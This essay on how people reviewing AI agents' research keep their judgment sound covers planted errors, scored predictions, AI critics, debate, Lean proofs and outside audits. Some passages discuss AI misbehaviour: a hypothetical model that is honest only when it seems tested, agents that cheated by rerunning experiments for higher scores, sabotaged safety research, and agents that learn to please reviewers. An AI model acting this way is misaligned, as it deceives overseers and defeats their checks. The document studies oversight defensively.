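A reviewer reads an agent's plan for an experiment, writes down what she expects and how confident she is, and only then looks at the result. For example, she might give a 70% chance that a probe trained on a small model will catch more than half of a larger model's lies. After many predictions, she can calculate her Brier score and compare her confidence with how often she was right. The written record also stops her from wrongly remembering that she expected a result, as some people may have done with emergent misalignment.

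Experiments suit this practice because their results come quickly. *My research process*, a guide to developing research judgment, compares learning that judgment to training a neural network on too little data. A researcher may get an experiment's result within hours or days but wait months to learn whether a research idea was good. The guide recommends learning more from each case, for instance by predicting a mentor's answer before hearing it. A reviewer who makes ten predictions a week will have 200 in about five months, enough to detect overconfidence of ten percentage points.

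A reviewer may already have some sense of which results she can predict. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked scientists and AI models 405 questions about the outcomes of recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. The scientists got about 20% right overall, but they got about 80% right on questions they considered feasible to answer without doing the experiment and about 5% right on those they considered infeasible. The models scored between 14% and 26%, and their accuracy stayed at about 20% even when they reported very high confidence. A reviewer who could judge which results she can predict as well as the scientists did could rely on her expectations for those results and ask for another experiment for the rest. She would need to check that she has this ability, since the study tested natural scientists on questions about their own fields.

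It is less clear that keeping score improves people's judgment. In the lens model studies, people didn't seem to learn much from outcomes alone, but they did improve when someone told them which cues mattered. So after a batch of predictions, a reviewer should look for what her misses had in common. She might find that she favors mathematically complex methods, as the experts did when Wen and colleagues asked them to compare research ideas. Those experts spent about nine minutes on each prediction, which gives an idea of the time a reviewer would need.

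Predictions can also show reviewers where to look for mistakes. The Conversation's *Predicting research results can mean better science and better advice* points out that a result that surprises experts may indicate a flaw in the study's design. If the design is sound and others replicate the result, the experts have learned something important. But a flawed experiment can also produce the result everyone expected.

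The main limit of this practice is that a reviewer can be excellent at predicting test results even when the tests measure the wrong thing. Bowkis and colleagues discuss this problem in connection with training AI agents, but it applies to people too. They contrast predicting the outcomes of existing honesty tests with the similar-looking task of designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. Suppose a model tells the truth whenever a question looks like a test and lies to users otherwise. A reviewer could predict its test scores almost perfectly, and so get an excellent Brier score, without learning that the model is dishonest.

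She can get somewhat closer by predicting whether a gain on one measure will show up on a very different one. Chen and colleagues ran two extra sets of experiments in which agents could use only methods that an AI judge considered novel. These methods did at least as well on the benchmarks as the ordinary ones. In the open-ended audits, the novel method for reducing power seeking did much better than the ordinary one, while the novel method for reducing sycophancy did worse. Predicting outcomes like these teaches a reviewer how far to trust a benchmark, provided that the audit is closer to what she cares about. She has to judge whether it is closer herself, and nobody can score that judgment for her.

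### Planting errors as a matter of routine

Many airports keep security officers alert with software that occasionally adds a prerecorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. An officer who notices a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether the software planted it. The software also tells officers when they miss a planted image. Officers therefore see images of threats more often and get feedback they would otherwise almost never get. According to Schwaninger and Wales's *One year later*, the idea is older than airport screening, and the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed it in 1964 in connection with radar operators.

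Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed almost 1.2 million planted threats that 728 officers had seen over four years at one European airport. The software added a threat to 2.9% of bags. The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Officers who did well on the planted threats tended to catch more of the real items, but officers as a whole caught only 79% of them, a lower rate than for the planted threats. Scores on planted threats therefore helped identify better officers but overstated how many real threats they would catch.

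The scores also took a long time to become informative. Officers needed to see roughly 100 planted threats each before about 70% of the variation in their scores reflected real differences between them. That is reliable enough for comparing groups but not for deciding about one person's job. By the last six months, officers needed 189 to reach the same level, because most were catching nearly all the planted threats and their scores were close together. They may have become more skilled or come to recognize the images, since the airport was replacing as few as 10% of them a year.

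The study by Buser and colleagues is good evidence that planted threats measure skill. But it had no comparison group working without planted threats, so it doesn't show how much they improve skill.

Clinical laboratories have a slower version of the same practice. In the United States, an outside organization typically sends them five samples three times a year and compares their answers with the correct ones. Staff must treat these like patients' samples, but they usually know which ones are tests and may take extra care. The forensic laboratory in Houston avoids this problem by hiding invented cases among its analysts' real ones. An AI laboratory that wants to know how well its reviewers normally perform should likewise hide planted errors in their regular work.

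### Making planted errors realistic

Planted errors train the wrong skill if people can recognize them as fakes. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) had 51 officers rate 600 of the airport images. They found something unrealistic in 34% of them, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. They found such flaws in 65% of the images where the software had added a threat to loose items in a tray, but in only 8% of those with a threat in a bag.

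This seems to have made only a small difference. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed the same images to 83 other officers. Threats that lined up oddly with the rest of the bag were easier to spot, but threats that seemed to pass through other objects were not. The researchers estimated that without the badly aligned images, the airport's miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

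Errors in research are probably harder to fake. When Litvak planted 100 errors in psychology papers to test AI reviewers, his first set was too basic, and the reviewers caught them immediately. To make good ones, he had to delete text as well as insert mistakes. In one paper, he removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. Deletions are especially useful for training people to review AI agents' work, because the agents sometimes leave out an obstacle or a failed comparison.

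*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a way to test judgment of scientific work, which a laboratory could adapt. Someone first establishes the right answer independently and saves a verified copy of the work, then introduces one known error. In some tests, reviewers are asked for an ordinary review, and in others they are explicitly asked for an audit. If they catch an error only when told to look for one, they have the necessary skill but aren't using it in ordinary reviews. If they miss it in both kinds of test, they probably need training or a different tool.

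The laboratory can also use the saved copy to restore the original before anyone builds on the altered version. Reviewers should then reread the paper, because it may contain real errors as well as the planted one. Airport officers likewise have to re-examine a bag after they find a planted threat. Buser and colleagues warn that officers may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it planted nothing there.

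*Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposed testing safety researchers by giving them faulty outputs, or a faulty model, without telling them, to see whether they would notice. If they missed fairly simple flaws, we shouldn't expect them to catch complex ones. The author now says the plan "mostly doesn't work in its current form", without explaining why, but thinks a similar approach might work. The audit experiment of November 2026, in which people with AI assistance struggled to identify sabotaged safety research, shows that at least one version is feasible. However, it was a one-time test, and nobody has tried using such tests as regular training for alignment reviewers.

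### Hard questions with known answers

Planted bugs give reviewers practice on questions with clear answers, but reviewers most need practice on questions of interpretation. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of such questions, mainly for research on how to supervise AI agents.

Reviewers could practice on research that finished after their AI assistant's training data was collected, so the assistant hasn't seen the results. A laboratory could give a reviewer and her assistant a project's notes, code and early results, and ask her what she would conclude or try next. She could then compare her answer with what the original researchers found. She must not know the outcome either, so unpublished projects from another team would work better than famous papers. The exercise gives quick feedback on a judgment that would normally take months to check, but only on questions that somebody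 has already resolved.

The other source of feedback is work that an expert can check but a novice can't. For example, a reviewer with little mathematical training could judge an AI-written proof, perhaps with help from a second AI system, and a mathematician could then tell her whether she was right. This would give her practice at judging work beyond her own ability, which reviewers may increasingly have to do. The mathematician could also compare ways of helping her, such as breaking the proof into smaller claims. But the method that works best on such proofs might not work on questions that no expert can answer.

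Bowkis and colleagues also suggest an exercise in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team tries to find them with AI help. The teams would record which kinds of error the second team missed. That could give a laboratory a better set of errors to plant than its staff would think of themselves.

### Judging before reading the AI's answer

Reviewers who see an AI system's conclusion first may look only for reasons to accept it. "Cognitive forcing" makes people think before they can accept a conclusion, for instance by hiding the AI's until they have committed to their own. Medicine and aviation used similar methods before modern AI, including checklists and a rule that a doctor must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

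The evidence on cognitive forcing is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarizes studies in which it reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations of the AI's advice did. Explanations can even make people more willing to accept wrong advice. In five studies with a total of 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. But in a study of 373 people who judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent, three kinds of cognitive forcing failed, especially among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

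*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which the methods that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. A busy reviewer could satisfy the rule without thinking, by typing the first thing that comes to mind. Warnings take less effort, and *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found in three experiments with invented diseases and tissue samples that they made people less likely to adopt an AI system's bias. None of these experiments involved reviewing research.

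A reviewer can't judge a 20-page report before reading any of it, so she would have to adapt the method. She could first read only the question and write down which comparisons she would need to see, what could go wrong, and what result would change her mind. She could then read the methods and data before the agent's interpretation. If her list includes a comparison with an ordinary model and the report has none, she will notice an omission she might otherwise have missed. This seems the most promising use of cognitive forcing for research, but it is an extrapolation from much shorter tasks.

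### Doing some of the work unaided

Airlines face a similar problem with pilots, who spend most of a flight supervising an autopilot. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allow, after flight data showed an increase in manual handling errors.

Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even if they rarely practiced. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as tracking their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognizing failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on did worse on these tasks.

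If research is similar, reviewers should spend their practice time designing experiments and interpreting results rather than writing all the code. The experts whom Jaffe and Sherburn compared with AI models worked this way, using AI only to help with the code. Reviewers could practice the same way, which would take much less time than doing everything by hand. Junior researchers probably need to write and debug some code as well, since the engineers who learned a new programming library with AI's help did worst on questions about finding errors.

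Having researchers work without AI is expensive. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while each agent cost about $4 an hour to run. Claude Opus 5.5 outperformed Jaffe and Sherburn's experts at about a thirtieth of their average cost per attempt. The cost of unaided work belongs in the budget for safety checks, because its purpose is to have people who can still judge the agents' work. A manager who looks only at output will see little reason to pay people to do by hand what an agent does better.

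Nobody knows how much practice is enough, because no study has compared researchers who do a tenth of their projects without AI with researchers who do none without it. A lab could start with a small share of unaided projects, then adjust it according to how well its reviewers catch planted errors.

### Explaining results and limiting their number

STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, has adopted rules for 2027 because AI tools now let people write papers on important problems without understanding them, according to its *Explaining the New Policies*. The organizers fear being flooded with papers and hosting talks by authors who can't answer basic questions about their own results.

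STOC limits each author to five submissions and requires a video talk for each paper. Its *Author Video Instructions* ask for 20 to 30 minutes on why the problem matters, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties the authors overcame. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but one of them must appear on screen and give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, though they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The papers are public and carry their authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it.

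A laboratory could similarly require a researcher to explain an agent's result to colleagues and answer their questions before anyone uses it in a safety assessment. People often discover gaps in their understanding when they have to explain something. Live questions would be a better test than a video, in which a person could read from an AI-written script. Even so, someone can understand an argument well and explain it clearly without noticing that it is wrong.

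STOC received 1,665 papers despite its limit on submissions per author, up from about 800 at each of the previous two conferences. The organizers had expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules. We can't tell how many would have arrived without the limit, and a limit per author doesn't stop the number of authors from growing. ICLR, a much larger machine learning conference, allows 20 papers per author for 2027 but only one for people who have never published at a major conference in the field.

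Explanations take time too. Watching every STOC video once would take 555 to 830 hours, or roughly six to eight hours per person if the 99 program committee members split the videos evenly. The organizers call the new rules experiments and won't announce the accepted papers until February 2027, so it is too early to know whether the videos help reviewers recognize bad papers.

A laboratory could more easily enforce a weekly limit on how many results each reviewer may approve, because it also controls how much work its agents produce. Reviewers would be under less pressure to hurry, but some useful research would be delayed or never done.

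### Checking a few results thoroughly

Suppose a team has 16 hours a week to recheck 100 reports it has already accepted. It could spend about ten minutes on each report, or a full day on each of two chosen at random. If 5% of the reports contain a serious flaw and a ten-minute check catches 10% of those flaws, the team will find one about every two weeks. If a full-day check catches 70%, it will find one about every 14 weeks.

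The thorough checks are still worth doing because they let the team estimate how many flaws its ordinary reviews miss, whereas quick checks leave nine in ten flaws undiscovered. After a year, the team will have checked about 100 reports. If the thorough checks catch every serious flaw and have found none, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of accepted reports contain one. If they catch only 70% of serious flaws, the limit rises to a little over 4%. These estimates are valid only if the team chooses the reports at random, because suspicious-looking ones wouldn't be representative of the rest.

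Quick checks can also make people too confident. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in ways that caused no obvious failure. When they missed the hidden defects, they were often still very confident. Some made only generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, and others saw evidence of a defect but misinterpreted it. In an earlier study of 12 people, participants accepted plausible work without much scrutiny and realized this only afterward.

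*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies keep records of this kind for random samples of their AI systems' research output. For each item, a company would record whether a person had reviewed it, how much AI had helped with the review, and any defects found later. It would also report how serious the defects were and how long they took to find. If serious defects became more common or took longer to find, the company would know its reviewers were falling behind.

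Random checks shouldn't replace thorough checks of the most important results. A team that randomly checks two reports in 100 will probably miss the one experiment that its whole safety assessment depends on. The team should always examine such experiments closely, but leave them out of the random sample when estimating how often ordinary review fails.

### Freezing the method before the result

Chen and colleagues made each agent write a short paper before training a model, so that it could not invent a justification for its method after seeing the result. The paper described the method, the reasons for it, at least five related works, the training data and the settings, but no results. The system then locked the text and published it alongside the score. A separate AI monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the paper left out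 an important detail. Any change to the code required a new approval.

The agents produced 1,601 methods this way, far more than anyone could have rerun by hand. Locked papers give reviewers a readable record of what the agents tried, including the methods that failed. Reviewers can also use them to make scored predictions, because they can read the whole method without seeing the result. The agents write the papers, so the extra human work is mainly reading.

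A locked method doesn't prevent lucky results. Chen and colleagues identified 39 cases of cheating among the 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those cases the agent had rerun the same model to try to get a higher score. The locked paper should therefore also state how many times the agent will run the experiment and which figure it will report, such as the average of all the runs.

The monitor and the agents all ran Claude Opus 4.8, so they could have overlooked the same mistakes. A person should occasionally compare a paper with the code herself. Chen and colleagues did not measure whether the papers helped people find errors.

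### One week for a team of four

These practices work better together because one often supplies what another needs. For example, four reviewers might each work 40 hours a week while their agents write 100 reports. The times below are illustrative, except for the nine minutes per prediction.

| Practice | What the team does | Team hours | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen methods | Agents lock each method and the number of runs; one person compares two with the code | 1 | Chen and colleagues used locked papers; nobody has tested their effect on reviewers |
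| Scored predictions | Each reviewer predicts ten results | 6 | Good for measuring calibration; weak evidence that it improves judgment |
| Planted errors | One person prepares four altered reports | 6 | Tested as a measure of skill in airports; extrapolated to research |
| Judging first | Each reviewer writes down what she needs to see in three important reports | 3 | Mixed results on short decisions; extrapolated to long reports |
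| Unaided work | Each reviewer spends half a day designing and interpreting an experiment | 16 | Extrapolated from pilots and programmers |
| Explaining | Each reviewer presents one result to the others for half an hour | 8 | No results yet from STOC |
| Random deep checks | Two people each spend a day on one accepted report | 16 | The statistics are standard; the detection rate is a guess |

On Monday the agents lock their methods and the reviewers make their predictions. During the week they review the reports, without knowing which ones contain planted errors, and take turns doing unaided work and deep checks. On Friday they present their results, learn which planted errors they missed, and look for patterns in their wrong predictions. A different person plants the errors each week and doesn't review those reports.

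The practices take 56 of the team's 160 hours, which leaves one hour for each of the 104 reports, including the planted ones. If the team only read reports, it would have 1.6 hours for each of the original 100. To keep that longer reading time, the team would have to limit its agents to about 61 new reports a week. A laboratory that can't accept less reading time or fewer reports could start by cutting unaided work for its experienced reviewers. Unaided work takes a lot of time and little direct evidence supports it, but junior reviewers have more to lose if they never learn the skill.

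The team will need time to collect enough data for reliable scores. At about one planted error a week, each reviewer would take two years to reach the 100 or so that airport officers needed for a reasonably reliable individual score. By pooling results from all four reviewers, the team could estimate their average hit rate to within about ten percentage points in 23 weeks.

Reviewers could also use planted errors to test the rest of the plan. For example, they could write down what they needed to see before reading half of the altered reports, and review the other half in their usual way. If writing this down first raised the share of errors they caught from 60% to 80%, they would need about 80 planted errors in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. One team reviewing four planted errors a week would take 40 weeks to get through all 160, but five teams that pooled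 their results could do it in eight.

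## AI critics, formal proof and outside review

A team that spends a third of its week keeping its judgment sound has less time for review, so laboratories also look for ways to reduce what reviewers have to judge. Other AI systems can search a report for errors, software can check a proof, and outsiders can examine a safety assessment. But reviewers may then have to trust a critic, a program or an outside expert whose work they can't judge any better than the original report.

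### What AI critics catch

Litvak tested eleven AI systems on his psychology papers. The best, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 planted errors for about 30 cents a paper. The medical reviewers caught far fewer, though the papers and errors were different. All eleven systems together caught 93. Running the same model again caught no more errors, so the gain came from using different systems.

One of the seven omissions that no system noticed was the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a careful reader would ask whether they had tried many analyses and published the one that worked. If the systems' misses had been independent, all eleven would have missed the same error about once in 6,500 errors. They did so seven times in 100, so a laboratory that multiplied their miss rates would greatly underestimate how many errors the panel misses.

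The critics also make a lot of comments. GPT-5.5 made 512 on the ten papers, and the eleven systems together made 3,641, counting duplicates. A reviewer who wanted all 93 catches would have to sort through about 364 comments per paper, which would take about six hours per paper at a minute per comment. Litvak did not measure how many comments were false alarms. The original papers had faults of their own, so a comment that matched no planted error could still be right.

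Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, did measure false alarms. They planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning preprints and gave the critics unaltered copies too. The table shows the share of planted errors caught by the two systems with the highest totals. Skepthical is the researchers' own system, and GPT-5.5 worked from long, detailed instructions.

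| Kind of error | Skepthical, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | Skepthical, machine learning | GPT-5.5, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 47% | 18% | 53% | 58% |
| Numbers | 80% | 80% | 91% | 91% |
| Mathematics | 74% | 76% | 78% | 91% |
| Other inconsistencies | 82% | 73% | 84% | 84% |
| **All** | **71%** | **61%** | **77%** | **81%** |

Skepthical probably did better on astrophysics citations because it has to open the cited papers and compare them with the claims. Claude Code, a coding agent, could have fetched those papers too but never did, and it caught 27% of the citation errors. In machine learning, the models seemed to have learned enough of the literature that fetching papers made little difference. A laboratory whose agents cite its own unpublished reports would be closer to the astrophysics case.

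Claude Code also caught more of the astrophysics errors when given detailed instructions (61%) than when asked in one sentence to write a referee report (29%). A reviewer therefore learns very little from hearing that "an AI checked it" unless she also knows which model did the checking, what it was told to look for and which checks it actually ran.

Skepthical raised 106 flags on the unaltered astrophysics papers, and 2.8% of them were clearly false. Most systems stayed below 10%. These are shares of the flags, so they can't be compared with a reviewer's false-alarm rate. Flags about mathematics were false much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning across the leading systems. Other AI models judged most of these flags, sometimes with the help of software, and they may make some of the same mistakes as the critics. People checked only the detection results for a single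 paper.

Zubeldia and colleagues excluded missing controls, inadequate experiments and questions of interpretation because these seldom have a clear right answer. Alignment reviewers need the most help with these problems, and a critic's score on citations and arithmetic is weak evidence of how well it would handle them.

### Scientists' ratings of AI reviews

Critics can also be useful on questions without an answer key, if experts agree that their criticisms are good. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from three AI systems.

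The scientists rated 92% of the criticisms from each paper's best human reviewer as correct, compared with 82% to 86% for the AI systems and 79% for the worst human reviewer. But the AI systems' correct criticisms tended to be more important. GPT-5.2 did best, with 60% of its criticisms rated correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer. The AI systems could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged almost nine, so the human reviews may have included more minor points.

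About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had made, and 82% of those were correct. The AI reviewers still could not replace the people. Three of them together commented on 83% of the things that the human reviewers had criticized, but made only 46% of the same criticisms. They also repeated one another more than people did. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from two different reviewers, 21% of the AI pairs made the same point, compared with 3% of the human pairs.

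The AI reviewers' recurring weaknesses included knowing too little about a subfield's methods and losing track of information spread over several files. Newer models may have improved on both. The study measured only how good the criticisms were, so it can't show how many serious errors every reviewer missed.

### From a good critique to a better verdict

An AI critic helps a human reviewer only if the reviewer reaches better verdicts with it. OpenAI tested this early on, in *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022). People judged summaries of short texts, some with eight AI-written critiques and some without. Those with critiques found 50% more flaws in model-written summaries. In summaries that people had deliberately written to mislead, the critiques raised the share of readers who spotted the intended flaw from 27% to 45%.

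The task was easy and took about ten minutes, yet more than half of the readers missed the intended flaw. The models were also better at recognizing that an answer was flawed than at explaining why. A critic like that may correctly flag a report without giving the reviewer a way to check the warning.

In a newer study of a harder task, Shenoy and colleagues asked auditors to spot sabotaged safety research. The auditors did little better than chance, even with AI help. Deliberate sabotage may be harder to find than an ordinary mistake, but the result is still a reason not to assume that when an AI critic scores well on planted errors, the person using it will also do well.

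Whether AI critics train reviewers probably depends on when reviewers read the critiques. If a reviewer writes down her own verdict first, each critique she can confirm shows her an error she missed, which is feedback she rarely gets. If she reads the critiques first, she gets less practice at searching for errors and is more prone to automation bias. Even if she writes her verdict first, she will learn mostly about the kinds of error critics catch. If they don't catch missing controls, for example, she could go years without hearing about one and wrongly conclude that she never overlooks them.

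### Debate and decomposition

Researchers also hope to use AI to turn a question that people can't judge into questions they can. Carlsmith discusses two methods for this, decomposition and debate. A researcher might use either one to check an agent's report that a probe trained on a small model will also detect lies in a much larger one.

In decomposition, someone splits the claim into smaller questions. For example, did the code calculate the detection rate correctly? Did the agent also test the probe on an ordinary model? Does the result hold with different random seeds? Do the two models represent lies similarly enough? People or AI systems answer each question, splitting it again if it is still too hard, and then someone combines the answers into a verdict on the original claim.

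In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides. The first gives reasons why the probe will work on the larger model, and the second attacks the weakest one, perhaps by pointing out that all the lies in the training data were about geography. The first must answer, and they continue until they disagree about something a human judge can check, such as whether the data contains lies about anything else. The judge then picks a winner, and the developer trains the systems to win. The hope is that a false claim has at least one weak point and that the opponent will find it, so the judge needs to examine only a small part of the argument. Developers could later train AI systems to imitate the judges and decide more debates than people have time for.

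The main objection is that some of the smaller questions may be as hard as the original one. The reviewer can check the code, the control and the random seeds, but she still has to decide whether the two models are similar enough. If the debaters agreed on every fact she can check and disagreed only about that similarity, she would have to rely on her own intuition or on whichever system argued better. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary crowd workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they split up the task and heard AI systems debate it.

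He is more hopeful about research at the level of the best human experts, which should be easier to evaluate than work far beyond it. He also suggests ways to test the methods. Researchers could have one system argue for an answer they know is true and another argue for a false one, then see which answer a judge new to the subject believes. They could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and see whether people who miss them can find them with AI help. They could also build a simulated society, have people use AI to forecast its future, then run the simulation to check the forecasts.

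A judge would learn from these exercises because someone can tell her afterward whether she was right. Nobody can do that in a real debate about a future model, so she might come to pick winners faster and more confidently while learning only which arguments she finds persuasive.

### How Lean checks a proof

A computer-checked proof is much safer to trust than a persuasive argument. In Lean, the most widely used proof assistant for AI-written mathematics, an author writes both the theorem and its proof as code. Lean treats a statement as a type (a kind of object) and a proof as an object of that type. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Lean checks that every function takes and returns objects of the right type, much as other programming languages stop a program from adding a number to a list of names.

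In Lean, a small core program called the kernel does this final checking. de Moura (2026) notes in *Lean* that other programs can check an exported proof independently. An AI system can use any method, however unreliable, to find a proof, because the kernel will reject the result if a single step fails. An author can mark a gap with the word "sorry", but Lean then reports that the proof is incomplete.

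The most striking example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function that encodes the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found while working with Claude. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), he released only a four-page note and the Lean code, without a paper. The code was 17 million lines long and would take more than six months to read at one line per second, day and night.

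The mathematicians and programmers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, confirmed the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
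2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and no other. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to compare it with Alpöge's theorem.
4. The proof is valid. Several independent programs accepted it, including two with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

### What the statement means

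Computers did most of the work in the last three checks, but the first needed people who understood the mathematics. A proof assistant can't check whether the formal statement matches what its author had in mind. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of formally stated open problems, uses the term "misformalization" for a formal statement that doesn't match the intended one. This can happen because the translation is wrong, or because the original statement leaves out a necessary detail or differs from what its author intended.

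In January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced that an AI system called Aristotle had proved one version of Erdős Problem 728, which the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed, but it was unclear whether Erdős had meant that version. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), another AI system then answered the intended question, and Aristotle turned the answer into a formal proof two days after the announcement. The proof checker Lean could confirm what Aristotle had proved, but people had to decide which version of the problem counted.

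AI systems can miss false statements when they check their own work. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes building a Lean library for statistical learning theory, which studies how well programs learn from data. Three false statements survived several rounds of AI self-checking. The agent kept leaving gaps in the proofs and proposing ever larger rewrites, until a person constructed counterexamples showing that the statements were false. The paper recommends that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it.

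Those statements were false, so the agent's repeated failures gave some warning. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended one could pass every check without any warning. In Buzzard's *Discussion* (2025), an online thread among Lean users, Eric Vergo, a self-described amateur, said he had spent about 100 hours having Claude Code write a proof of more than 3,000 lines. Lean accepted it, but he did not know enough to tell whether it proved what he intended. Kim Morrison proposed that such projects put the main statement in a separate file that relies only on Mathlib, so that a reviewer can focus on it. The people who verified the Riemann hypothesis used much the same method a year later. AxiomProver, an AI system that Ono and Zhang describe in an appendix to *A sum formula for finite subspaces in function fields* (2026), also writes the statement and the proof as separate files.

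### How much of alignment research proofs can cover

Only a small part of alignment research could take this form today. Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis means, even though nobody has proved it. But nobody has a formal statement of "this model is honest with its users", and writing one would require contestable definitions of honesty, users and the situations that count. Carlsmith considers experiments more central than formal methods to most empirical alignment research.

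A proof assistant could verify that a program correctly calculates the lie-detecting probe's detection rate. It couldn't establish that the probe will work on a larger model unless someone first stated that claim mathematically, with assumptions that hold for the model. Formal proof therefore helps most with theorems and some code, where reviewers already have the most reliable cues. It saves them time for harder questions but doesn't make the answers to those questions easier to check.

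A reviewer who accepts a Lean proof without reading it is still deferring, but with very good reason. Mathematicians relied on Lean in a similar way before AI systems wrote such proofs. When Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his proofs, a team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified it in Lean without fully understanding the proof, according to slides from Lean (2026).

The reviewer also loses a chance to learn. In the same online thread, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that a machine-made proof can pass every test yet lack the insight that people gain while working on a proof, partly from failed attempts. She can still get useful practice deciding whether the formal statement captures the informal claim. That skill is closer to what alignment reviewers need than checking algebra, and an unexpected failure to prove a statement gives her some feedback on how well she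 judged the match.

### Trusting the process that produced the work

When people can't check work directly, Carlsmith suggests judging it by how it was produced. To assess a string theory textbook's accuracy, a reader can try to follow the physics or look into the authors' reputations and the publisher's review process. People usually do both. In another example, a detective believes Bob's detailed, consistent alibi partly because she doubts that he could invent one that good. If Bob were vastly more intelligent, the same details would be much weaker evidence.

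Evidence about an AI researcher could come from testing how well its performance on easy problems carries over to harder ones that people can still check. Carlsmith thinks such testing could be extremely powerful if the AI isn't deliberately misleading anyone, because people can observe it in vast numbers of situations. They could also look inside the model for evidence of what it is trying to do. That would help, but a model that sincerely tries to get the right answer can still be wrong.

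An agent's perfect record on work people can check is weak evidence about the work they can't. Suppose an agent completes 300 randomly chosen checkable tasks without an error. A reviewer can then be 95% confident that its error rate on checkable tasks is below about 1%. But if people can't check a fifth of the agent's work, all of that fifth could be wrong, and its overall error rate could be almost 21%. To rule that out, the reviewer needs a reason to think that the agent does about as well on the tasks nobody can check.

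When an agent is trained for approval, a researcher has reason to worry that its success on tasks people can check won't carry over to tasks they can't. An agent that has learned to be right and one that has learned to satisfy its reviewers could behave identically on every checkable task. Testing on harder checkable tasks might not distinguish them either, because the two agents differ only where the reviewers' judgment fails.

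People already trust colleagues partly on their records, and this often works. Human expertise is uneven too, but people have far more experience of which abilities go together in humans than in AI systems. A reviewer can practice predicting an agent's performance on harder tasks whose results can be checked, then score her predictions. This would teach her to judge the agent, but she could practice for years without getting better at judging its research.

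### METR's reviews of Anthropic

People outside the laboratory may catch mistakes that its own staff have stopped noticing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the risks of the company's models as of mid-July. Its section on misalignment breaks the argument into eight claims, a real-world example of decomposition. Several of these claims require the kinds of judgment that are hardest to check. One is that Anthropic's list of possible threats is sufficient. Another is that experience with earlier models makes it unlikely that the current ones have a severe, widespread problem that nobody has found. This claim depends on extending trust from one system to the next. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment.

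In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

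The reviewers had read an internal version of the report. It included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which made the reviewers think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Readers of the public version could not have discovered this themselves, so the review gave them new information as well as a second opinion.

But the internal report was also the reviewers' only source. They could judge whether its evidence supported its conclusions, but they could not independently check whether the experiments were sound. If Anthropic's researchers had overlooked a flaw in an experiment, METR would probably have missed it too. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two teams that had each tested the models.

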